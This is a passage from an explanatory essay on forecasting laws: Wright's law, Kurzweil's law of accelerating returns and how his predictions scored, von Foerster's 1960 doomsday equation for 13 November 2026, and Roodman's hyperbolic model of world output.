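| Unit costs, 523 products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that production and the passage of time contributed roughly equally. A regression on the labor hours without a time trend gave a learning rate of 20 percent, the same as Wright's. In the other two data sets, adding the trend cut the estimate of b almost in half. If an equal split applied to the subsidized product described earlier, its cost after five years would be about $60, compared with $52 under Wright's law and $70 under Moore's.

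Of the three estimates, the one for labor hours is the most secure; it held up under nearly every check. In the contract prices, the effect of production disappeared when the researchers allowed each branch its own time trend, although the margin of error was wide. They also left out the Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other common goods at rising prices. The researchers had to estimate prewar output of each product, and other plausible estimates raise the time trend's share to as much as about 70 percent.

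The study also can't show why production lowered costs. It had no monthly figures for research on each product, so the measured effect of production may include the effect of research that grew along with it. Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers, while solar panels and batteries change from one generation to the next, so the wartime split may not apply to them.

### Solar power and rising costs

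Solar power is the usual modern example of Wright's law. Goff cites estimates of a 24 percent learning rate for solar and 15 percent for wind, against 1.4 percent for hydroelectricity and 3 to 4 percent for American shale oil. Some forecasters apply the same reasoning to batteries and hydrogen electrolyzers, and conclude that a rapid switch to clean energy would pay for itself. These rates come from fitting cost to cumulative production, so they may include the effects of research, scale and cheaper materials. Solar did not follow the curve every year, and Nagy and colleagues report that its costs rose for a time before 2010, partly because materials became more expensive.

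A learning rate can also decline as a product matures. Goff explains that parts with low learning rates come to make up more of the cost, which can happen in anything with many parts. Suppose that half of a product's initial cost is in a part with a learning rate of 30 percent, and half is in a part with a rate of 5 percent. The first doubling makes the whole product 17.5 percent cheaper. After ten doublings, the slow part makes up about 95 percent of the remaining cost, and the next doubling saves only 6 percent. *An Analysis of Learning Curve Theory & Diminishing Rates of Learning* (Hogan, 2020) found declining learning rates in some of 169 products bought by the US military, but not in most.

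Costs have sometimes risen as production accumulated, and estimates for nuclear power, onshore wind and some gas plants include negative learning rates. Goff argues that building more of something can't plausibly make it more expensive, so a negative rate must reflect causes that the formula leaves out. One such cause is a change in the product. According to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), the cost of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law well, but the company's later cars performed better and cost more.

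Interruptions are another cause. When Boeing cut B-17 production to prepare for a newer bomber, the labor per airframe rose from 15,316 hours to 21,357 in four months. Wright's law can't account for this increase, because cumulative production never falls. *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, proposes that experience depreciates, so that recent output counts for more than old output. Lafond and colleagues tested this idea on the wartime records, but it improved the fit only slightly. If experience does fade, ending a subsidy abruptly will lose part of the saving it paid for.

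## The law of accelerating returns

Some forecasters believe that the rate of improvement rises in a regular way. The American historian Henry Adams proposed such a law of acceleration in 1904. In 1909 he divided history into a religious phase of 90,000 years, a mechanical phase of 300, an electrical phase of 17 and an ethereal phase of 4, according to Díez Faixat, in *Beyond Darwin*. Each phase lasts about the square root of the one before, and after the last one thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities". The sequence ends in 1921 if the mechanical phase ended in 1900, or around 2025 if that phase lasted a century longer. The French philosopher François Meyer proposed a *loi d'accélération évolutive*, or law of evolutionary acceleration, in 1947. Meyer and Vallee (1975), in *The dynamics of long-term growth*, projected a faster-than-exponential curve to a "singular point" in 2026.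 The Gralien Report, a blog, quotes them as calling infinite growth in a finite time "absurd". They expected regulation or catastrophe to slow growth soon.

### Kurzweil's argument

Ray Kurzweil named the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and defended it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and describes two kinds of feedback. First, people use the tools from one stage to make the next, so each stage arrives sooner. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil gives the example of computer design: engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 they were using computers that worked out many details of the next design. Second, people invest more in a technology as it becomes more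 cost-effective, which raises its growth rate further.

Kurzweil accepts that any single method, which he calls a paradigm, eventually reaches a limit. He says that each paradigm follows an S-curve, but that a new one takes over as the old one levels off, so the overall trend continues. He counts five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips. His argument depends on a successor being ready in time. His evidence is that this had already happened four times, which is a small sample, and his theory does not explain why the next successor should arrive in time.

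Kurzweil also claims that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will amount to about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The figure comes from counting each decade at the rate reached at its end, which gives 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. More seriously, he never defines a unit of progress, so nobody can check either number.

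Kurzweil's strongest point is that people tend to project the current pace forward, even when the pace is rising. When the Human Genome Project began, critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the existing speed, but scientists finished it slightly ahead of their 15-year schedule.

Kurzweil uses the word "singularity" for a period when change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow. He expects it around 2045, when people will have merged with machine intelligence. His formula for computing is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and unlike Meyer and Vallee's curve, it never reaches infinity.

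### The computing chart

Kurzweil's best-known chart shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century. On semi-logarithmic axes the points curve upward. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil fitted this formula:

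C = 10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

where C is the number of calculations per second for $1,000 in year y. The formula's doubling time shrinks from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. Its forecast was that $1,000 would buy the capacity of a human brain around 2023 and that of all human brains around 2049. Kurzweil put one brain at 20 million billion calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, working 200 times a second. Because the curve is so steep, an error of ten times in this estimate would shift the date by only about three years.

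He supports the curve with a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing available:

dW/dt = c × W

where c is a constant. The solution is an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time, so better tools alone don't produce acceleration in this model. To get it, Kurzweil adds spending on computers, N, which he assumes grows exponentially:

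dW/dt = c × N × W

Now the growth rate of W is c × N, which rises exponentially along with spending. If spending stopped growing, the doubling time would stop shrinking. The solution Kurzweil prints is slightly wrong because it simplifies to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises by a constant amount each year.

The model also assumes that doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues found that far more researchers working on chips produced no faster growth, which counts against this. Their measure of effort is researchers rather than Kurzweil's computing, but both are inputs to the same research.

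The forecasts for the years after 2000 are an out-of-sample test of the formula. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars, or about $6,000 in 2019 dollars, would match his estimate of the brain's computing speed. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this prediction with an Apple iMac Pro that cost more than $10,000 and performed 11 trillion calculations per second, about 1,800 times too slow. The comparison is unfavorable to Kurzweil because graphics cards did more arithmetic per dollar, and because he was counting the simple calculations used in neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Even after adjusting by a factor of 100, the iMac Pro was still 18 times too slow.

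A steady exponential would have predicted the speed of ordinary arithmetic better than Kurzweil's formula did. The formula gives about 5.7 billion calculations per second for $4,000 in 1999. Doubling that every two years gives about 6 trillion in 2019, within a factor of two of the iMac Pro. A comparison with cheaper hardware would imply a somewhat shorter doubling time, but there is little sign of the acceleration that distinguishes Kurzweil's law from Moore's. Flamm's figures show that the yearly gains of Intel desktop processors shrank instead.

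Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was much closer. He expected one to match his estimate of the brain's computing speed by 2010, and IBM's Sequoia reached that speed at its peak in 2012. Supercomputers can keep getting faster even when chips improve slowly, because governments can buy more chips.

### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's other chart covers a far longer period, from the origin of life to the computer. He listed major events and plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the first event happened. On log-log axes the points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps shrink from billions of years to decades.

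Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, fitted a curve to a standard list of this kind, which runs from the origin of the Milky Way through the Cambrian explosion to the emergence of democracy. The rate of milestones per year in year t was

2.054/(2029 − t)

The wait for the next milestone is always about half the time remaining until 2029. A second list, compiled separately, gave 2027. Taken literally, this pattern implies that infinitely many milestones will occur before the end of the decade.

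The same line can appear without any acceleration. Suppose that important events have always happened at a constant rate, but that people remember fewer of them the further back they look, in inverse proportion to their age. If A is an event's age and k is a constant, the list contains k/A events per year at that age, so the average gap between events is A/k. Taking logarithms gives

log(gap) = log(A) − log(k)

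which is a straight line with a slope of 1. Bellina and colleagues' fit has the same form, with k equal to 2.054 and ages counted back from 2029 instead of the present.

For example, a writer in 2020 might list events from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years ago. The gaps between them are 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years, which appear to shrink toward zero at the present. A writer with the same habits in the year 1020 would have produced the same pattern, ending in 1020. If memory explains the pattern, the date of the supposed singularity will always fall close to the date of the list. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this possibility in 2006, suggesting that the further back history books go, the longer the periods they cover in about the same space. The choice of categories can have a similar effect, since the Cambrian explosion counts as one event although it lasted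 millions of years, while a modern list may count the telephone and the radio separately.

Theodore Modis, who compiled one of the standard lists of milestones, accepts that change sped up but denies that it will keep accelerating. He argues that natural growth processes follow S-curves, so the gaps between milestones should widen again. According to Integral World, David LePoire, who also studies these lists, likewise expects a turning point followed by a gradual slowdown.

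Kurzweil defended his argument by collecting 15 lists of major events from different sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, and showing that they all gave a similar line. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit his theory, but not the objection that people remember recent events better, because all the compilers lived at about the same time and relied on the same historical record.

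A better defense is a mechanism that would produce real acceleration. Bellina and colleagues model new things as combinations of existing ones. Each new element increases the number of possible combinations, and therefore the rate of innovation, by a fixed percentage. The model reproduces the straight line, but they chose the percentage, 67 percent per milestone, to best fit the standard list. They say they know of no specific mechanism behind these transitions, and they warn against using the fit for long-term prediction. When the model proceeds in separate steps, as real events do, it never reaches infinity at a finite date.

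Bellina and colleagues also examined US patents, which avoid the memory problem because officials count them as they are granted. The number of patents grew exponentially, but at a lower rate after about 1860. Although a patent is a much smaller event than a milestone, this series shows no lasting acceleration. The milestone chart is weak evidence for the law, because fading memory would produce the same line even if the pace of events had never changed.

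### Scoring the predictions

Kurzweil also made many predictions about technology and daily life with target dates, and several people have scored them. He reviewed his own 1999 predictions for 2009, counted 108, and rated 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. He later reviewed 147 predictions.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong (not the forecasting scholar cited earlier) divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers and a separate group recruited through the website Youtopia scored them on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 judgments on 105 statements. *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores* lists the average score and level of disagreement for each statement. In 2022 a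 software engineer checked the Wikipedia list that one admirer had cited to support the 86 percent figure.

| Who scored | Predictions | Judged true or mostly true |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia group | 172 for 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% |
| Software engineer | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

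The volunteers judged 46 percent of the 2009 statements false or mostly false, and the Youtopia group judged 57 percent so. For 2019, about 65 percent were judged false or mostly false, and half of all the judgments were "false".

Much of the gap between Kurzweil's scores and independent scorers' comes from how he interprets his own predictions. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, by the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum, gives several examples. Kurzweil had predicted that people would commonly use translation software on phone calls by 2009, and he counted this as correct because a few smartphone apps appeared at the end of that year. He also defended his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be common, although a 2008 market survey put their expected share of the non-memory chip market in 2015 at only about 6 percent. The independent scorers could be too strict. Some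 statements were vague enough to support either verdict, and more than a tenth of the 2009 judgments were "cannot decide".

None of these scores has a proper baseline. Armstrong considered even 30 percent much better than chance, because a random guess about the future is almost always wrong. But an informed person in 1999 would not have guessed at random. Rennie points out that Kurzweil's famous 1990 forecast of a society using networked computers described something that already existed in France, where by 1987 people were using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and exchange messages. To measure Kurzweil's skill, a researcher would need to score other forecasters from the same years by the same rules.

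Kurzweil's computing forecasts were more accurate than his predictions about daily life. The supercomputer forecast was two years late, and even the desktop forecast was right about the direction and partly right about the scale. The largest failures for 2019 concerned virtual reality. All the volunteers who scored the 2019 predictions rejected five of them, including that phone calls would routinely use three-dimensional images and that convincing artificial touch would be widely available. In 2001 Kurzweil also predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. Life expectancy in the United States was then rising by about 0.2 years per year, and the rate did not increase.

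Predictions about daily life depend on more than cheap computing to come true. Someone has to design the product, and people have to want it. Kurzweil predicted that most meetings and lessons would take place online in 2019. That did not happen until 2020, when the pandemic moved them online for a time, although the technology had been ready for years. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that Kurzweil's predictions about software held up better than those about hardware and medicine. Kurzweil expected neural networks to be in wide use by 2019, which few people in 1999 would have guessed from the trends of the time.

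### The 2029 forecast

The deadline for Kurzweil's most important dated prediction has not yet passed. He expects that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). He also has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that an AI will be able to pass as human by then. The bet is an easier test because it involves conversation but not physical work.

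When Rennie wrote in 2010, neuroscientists and AI researchers objected that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to build such a machine. As of December 2026, AI systems hold fluent conversations, write complex software and prove difficult theorems, so that objection is much weaker and 2029 is no longer an eccentric date. These systems still can't do everything a person can, most obviously in physical work, so the stricter version of the forecast remains open.

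If the forecast comes true, it will only partly support the law. In 2001 Kurzweil thought the most promising route was to scan the brain in detail, eventually with tiny robots traveling through its blood vessels, and copy its design. He also predicted that computers would learn by reading the world's literature, which is much closer to what happened. His date also relied on the computing power of a brain being available for $1,000 in 2023. AI companies have instead trained their leading systems in data centers with many thousands of expensive chips. How soon such systems match people therefore depends partly on how much companies spend, which Kurzweil assumed would keep growing.

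## Hyperbolic growth and the doomsday forecast for 13 November 2026

Kurzweil's curve for computing keeps getting steeper but is finite on every date, whereas a hyperbolic curve becomes infinite on a specific date. Forecasters have applied hyperbolic laws mainly to world population and world output. The most famous of these forecasts was for Friday 13 November 2026.

### The equation

The law is

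dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

where y is the population or output, and s and B are constants. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s × y^B. If B is 0, the growth rate is always s and growth is exponential. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises with size, and each doubling of y multiplies it by 2^B. With B equal to 1, a population twice as large grows at twice the rate. With B equal to 0.5, its growth rate is 41 percent higher.

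A new variable, z = y^(−B), makes it easier to see why this kind of growth reaches infinity. As y grows, z shrinks, and z is zero only when y is infinite. The rate of change of z is

dz/dt = −B × y^(−B−1) × dy/dt = −sB

which is constant. So z falls in a straight line, and a line that falls at a steady rate must reach zero. If today's growth rate is g, the wait is 1/(B × g) years. A population growing 2 percent a year would reach infinity in 50 years if B were 1, in 100 years if B were 0.5, and in 500 years if B were 0.1. Converting z back into y gives the hyperbolic curve, y = a/(T − t)^(1/B), where T is the date of infinity.

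Any positive B therefore gives a finite date at which the quantity becomes infinite, and the size of B affects only how soon that date comes. Steady exponential growth requires B to be exactly 0. Kurzweil's double exponential never reaches infinity in finite time because its growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the quantity, which increases more slowly than any positive power.

### More people, more ideas, more people

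The economist Michael Kremer gave the law its best-known explanation in 1993. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas. Unlike a tool, an idea can be used by everyone at once. Coefficient Giving quotes Thomas Jefferson, who compared this to lighting one candle from another, which leaves the first no dimmer. Kremer also assumed, following the economist Thomas Malthus, that whenever people can produce more food, the population grows until income per person is back at subsistence level.

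Suppose output is A × P^α, where A is technology and P is population. The exponent α is below 1 because each extra person working the same land adds less output. Output per person is then A × P^(α−1), which is constant under Malthus's assumption. When technology improves by 1 percent, the population must therefore rise by 1/(1 − α) percent to bring income per person back down, or 3 percent if α is two-thirds. Since technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population, the population's percentage growth rate is also proportional to its size, which means that B is 1.

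Kremer tested this against population estimates going back a million years, comparing the growth rate between successive dates with the population at the time. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that Kremer's estimate of B was 1.22 for the data up to 1960, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.11. Another version of the test gave 1.03. Both are close to the predicted value of 1, but they depend on very uncertain figures for the ancient world.

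Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact with one another. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, the rising sea cut off Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. When Europeans reached the other regions after 1492, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out. This comparison is better evidence for the mechanism than the world total, which provides only one case. But there are only five regions, and they also differed in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

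The mechanism works only while more output leads to more people, but from the late nineteenth century, parents in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose.

### The formula of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department, proposed almost the same law in *Doomsday* (1960), three decades before Kremer. They began with the usual model of animal populations, such as fruit flies in milk bottles, in which crowding lowers the growth rate until the population levels off along a logistic curve. They argued that humans differ because they can communicate, so a larger population can form a stronger coalition against nature, and its growth rate might rise with its size.

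They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to copy one another. The curve that fitted them best was

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of 1.01, almost the same as Kremer's later estimates. The curve typically missed the historical estimates by about 7 percent.

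The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so the fit could not identify a particular year, let alone a day. The fraction 0.87 corresponds to 13 November, but that was also von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, called the date a joke in an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026). Roodman suspects that von Foerster and his co-authors picked the date fairly informally and then fitted the other two constants around it.

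Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that, with the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This tests only whether the estimated date was stable, not whether the formula predicted later populations. They also ran the formula backward, which gave about 200,000 people a million years ago and placed the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They presented this as a bit of fun, but it shows that a formula can closely fit two thousand years of data and still fail badly outside them.

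Readers have disagreed ever since about how serious the paper was. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers. Von Foerster had trained as a magician. The first plan was for humanity to "choke" to death, but this was changed to "squeezed to death". When *Science* received critical letters, he defended the article with a straight face, and he wrote a withering reply to one letter before learning that its author was joking. He never published on human population again.

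Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the 1960 paper with von Foerster. By this account, von Foerster wanted to show that a model with unchanging behavior was hopeless, and that people should control population growth before the planet's limits did it for them. The 1960 paper's subtitle supports this reading by making the forecast conditional on the population growing as it had for two thousand years. Its last section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level. In 1960 that would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family.

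### How the forecast turned out

The table compares the formula and a simple baseline with United Nations estimates. The baseline assumes that the population would keep growing 20 percent a decade, as it did from 1950 to 1960, when it rose from about 2.5 billion to 3.0 billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Baseline (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
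| 1975 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 9.0 | 7.9 |

For three decades the population was larger than the formula predicted. James Serrin in 1975 and Stuart Umpleby in 1987 both pointed out in *Science* that it was ahead of the forecast. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. After that it failed quickly. The formula gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026, while the actual population in October was about 8.3 billion (DeGeurin 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

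The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. Moving doomsday to the latest date within the margin, in 2032, and keeping the other constants the same still gives almost 15 billion people for 2020. The baseline was more accurate than the formula in every year in the table, including the years when the formula seemed to be working. Part of its advantage is that it starts from the right population in 1960, when the formula was already 7 percent too low.

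Growth rates showed the departure from the formula earlier than population totals did. Coefficient Giving puts the peak of world population growth at 2.1 percent a year, in 1968, when the formula implied 1.7 percent. Between 1975 and 1987 the population grew about 1.8 percent a year, while the formula implied 2.2 percent. So when Umpleby reported that the world population was still ahead of schedule, its lead had already been shrinking for some years. A total includes all past growth, so it can stay above a forecast long after growth has fallen below the forecast rate.

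The main cause was a fall in fertility. Roodman cites UN figures of 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that the global birth rate is roughly half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues had said their peoplo-stat would need a cut of about this size. The fall came mostly from parents' decisions, although some governments also used coercion. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

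In November 1960 a housewife in Nova Scotia who had read about the paper in *Time* wrote to von Foerster that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation "would soon be regulated". MacEachern found her letter in the archive. Her forecast held up better than the formula because it dealt with the cause of population growth.

The formula's failure does not show that its account of the past was wrong. Javier Birchenall made a similar distinction in *Science* as the date approached. According to Rocha, his article credits the paper with a real advance in modeling and some successful predictions, while also noting its final failure. The authors were also right that food production would keep pace. When many of their contemporaries expected famine, they concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would be adequate for at least three more generations. Their mistake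 was to treat the link between population size and growth as permanent.

### From population to world output

The economist David Roodman applied the law to gross world product (GWP) instead of population. As families became smaller, each person produced more, so output growth slowed less than population growth. He wrote his paper in 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026.

The argument for accelerating output is more general than Kremer's. Coefficient Giving illustrates it with an economy that produces one unit of output from one unit each of labor, capital, education and technology. Suppose that in one generation people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labor, capital and education would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output quadruples. The next generation can then invest four times as much. Each input grows from 2 units to 6, and output grows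 ninefold, to 36. The growth rate keeps rising because better technology makes all the other inputs more productive.

Standard growth theory rules out this result by assumption. In Robert Solow's 1950s model, technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model, and the economy settles into steady growth. Roodman shows that if every input, including technology and population, depends on output, the economy almost never grows steadily and instead either shrinks toward nothing or explodes.

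To fit the law to history, he added random shocks:

change in Y per year = s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y + shock

where Y is GWP. The constant δ (delta) is negative and represents the loss of productive capacity as buildings decay and people forget skills. The shocks stand for events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. A shock in one century changes the size of the economy and therefore its growth in every later century. In 20 simulated histories that all began with the economy of 10,000 BCE, one reached infinity before 3000 BCE and others had not done so by the year 5000.

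The output data run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46, and a 3.5-fold increase in output doubles it. The median date at which output reaches infinity is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years in either direction. The probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69, which doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong.

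Roodman repeated the calculation with different data:

| Data | B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with ancient figures much lower | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with ancient figures much higher | 0.62 | 2043 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE | About 0.5 | 2175 |

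The dates for GWP are close together, but they are not independent, because every version relies on much the same population estimates. Most people lived near subsistence before about 1800, so early GWP is little more than population multiplied by a constant. The date for population is more than a century later because that series includes the fall in fertility.

The value of B also depends on the method. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* used GWP estimates by the economist Brad De Long and found that growth rates rose roughly linearly with the size of the economy, which would put B near 1. When Roodman fitted his own model to De Long's figures, he got 0.52. His estimate of B for population is about half of Kremer's. He criticizes Kremer's method for not tracking how random shocks compound over time. In simulated histories where Roodman knew the true B, estimates from Kremer's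 method varied almost three times as much as those from his own. But they were only about 0.02 too high on average, far too little to explain the gap between his estimate and Kremer's.

### Slower growth since 1960

Roodman's most useful test was a series of hindcasts. For each date in his data, he fitted the model to earlier figures only, simulated thousands of paths forward, and recorded the percentile at which actual GWP fell among them. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Instead, high and low results came in runs. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, higher than in 95 percent of the simulations, and GWP in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The four results since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

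Roodman accepts that the model fails on both counts. The industrial revolution was more sudden than the model allows, and growth since 1960 has been slower and steadier. The recent errors matter more for forecasting. The preferred version of the model gave a median date for reaching infinity of 2031 with data up to 2000, and 2047 with data up to 2019. The predicted wait therefore fell by only three years, from 31 to 28, over those nineteen years.

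This is because the model predicts growth from the size of the economy and ignores how fast the economy has been growing lately. The wait until infinity is 1/(B × g), where g is the current growth rate. With B equal to 0.55, a wait of 28 years from 2019 implies growth of about 6.5 percent a year. But GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 percent a year. At that rate, the wait is 50 years, until about 2069. At the 2.5 percent that many economists expect for this century, it is 73 years. These calculations leave out random shocks, but they show that the 2047 date is so early largely because the model's growth rate is higher than the actual one.

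The date also doesn't show when a new technology will arrive. The model estimates how growth rises with size while extra output leads to more people and more ideas. Falling fertility has weakened that feedback, and the model contains no information about when a new technology might restore it. It therefore doesn't support some people's argument that advanced AI must arrive by the 2040s because history points to explosive growth by then and only advanced AI could cause it.

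Roodman's main defense is that economists have no good theory of steady growth either and usually just assume it. The most plausible explanation ties it to steady population growth, but U.S. population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7 percent. Coefficient Giving adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, so the last half-century may be a pause.

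In semi-endogenous growth models, technology advances because people do research, but each advance is harder than the last, so steady progress requires a growing number of researchers. Countries kept adding researchers even as population growth slowed, by moving a larger share of their workers into research and educating more of them. These models can explain both the acceleration before about 1900 and the steadier growth since. They also imply that growth will slow when the world's population levels off and the share of researchers stops rising.

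The disagreement is about how quickly ideas get harder to find and whether more output still leads to more people. The parameter φ (phi) measures how the difficulty of finding ideas changes as technology advances. If φ is 0, a given research budget always adds the same amount to technology. If φ is −1, doubling technology halves what the budget adds. Roodman calculates a φ of about −3 from Bloom and colleagues' American data, so each doubling of technology cuts the yield of research to an eighth. Growth in his example economy can still explode, because φ would have to be below −9 to prevent it.

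That threshold assumes that higher output increases the population. If population is fixed and Roodman's other numbers stay the same, the threshold rises to about −1.6. A φ of −3 is well below that, so the model no longer predicts an explosion. Roodman does let technology discourage childbearing in his example, but only slightly, with each doubling of technology reducing the share of output that goes to raising children by about 7 percent. Fertility has fallen by half since the 1950s, so a fixed population may describe the coming decades better than his assumption does.

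### How good are the ancient data?

The case for calling the acceleration a law depends on evidence from before 1500, because a rise in growth rates only around the industrial revolution would be a single event. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found the pre-1500 sources mostly unreliable. For example, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE appear to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

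Errors in early population estimates can change whether growth appears to have sped up. The standard figures, from the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, are about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, the population doubled about every 1,850 years before the year 1 and about every 1,130 years afterward, so growth sped up. If the true population in the year 1 was 50 percent higher, at 255 million, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth slowed. An error of this size is quite possible, since one database that Roodman uses puts the uncertainty for that year at 75 percent in either direction.

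Roodman's robustness checks do not fully answer this objection. He raised or lowered all the ancient figures together, with smaller changes for more recent dates, which leaves the general shape of the curve in place. The checks do not test whether growth was uneven but had no upward trend for thousands of years and then jumped.

Garfinkel thinks that a one-off transition around the industrial revolution explains the evidence at least as well. He also found that the best of the archaeological data that economists had not used before was weakly at odds with a steady acceleration. He argues that Kremer's model probably exaggerates innovation's role in early farming societies, and that it may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters comes from more recent data. In a related account, the economist Robin Hanson describes history as a few separate periods of exponential growth,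 each faster than the last.

A comment under Garfinkel's post accepts most of the criticism of the data but draws a different conclusion. It argues that dropping the figures for the years 1 to 1500 removes some evidence for continuous acceleration but also some of the best evidence against it, since growth in that period was slower than a smooth hyperbola would predict. The commenter adds that growth from 1500 to the twentieth century, where the data are better, rose continuously and fits a series of separate exponentials badly. A model with several periods also has more constants to adjust, so it should fit the past better even if it is wrong.

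Garfinkel also disputes a narrower claim than a singularity requires. He defines the hyperbolic hypothesis as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1, but a B of 0.55 would also produce a singularity. To rule one out, a critic has to show that B was 0 or less, or that whatever made it positive has stopped working. The ancient data are too poor to show the first, but the fall in fertility is strong evidence for the second.

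Roodman's own hindcasts support part of Garfinkel's case. They underestimated world output three times in a row, which should not have happened if the nineteenth century had simply continued a long acceleration. But one sudden jump does not rule out another, and Garfinkel concludes only that there is less reason to expect a future explosion than the smooth curve suggests.

### What a forecast of infinity can mean

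Nobody in this debate expects infinite output, and Roodman gives several reasons why the mathematics breaks down before that point. The equation treats innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread instantly around the world, while real inventions take time to spread. If an economy grows in separate steps, its output can become enormous without becoming infinite. Energy and raw materials are limited, and the model's constants stay fixed even though people change their behavior when conditions change.

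He added natural resources to his simulated economy to see what limits might do. The resources renewed slowly, and economic activity used them up. They brought the explosion forward by about a thousand years, but the explosion then exhausted them and output collapsed to zero. He therefore reads the model as a warning of instability in either direction, not as a forecast of what will happen in 2047.

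Roodman considers AI the most likely cause if growth accelerates again. Machines that could do research would restore the feedback that falling fertility weakened, because a richer economy could build more of them. Some forecasters now apply the same equation to AI research.

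## S-curves and separate growth modes

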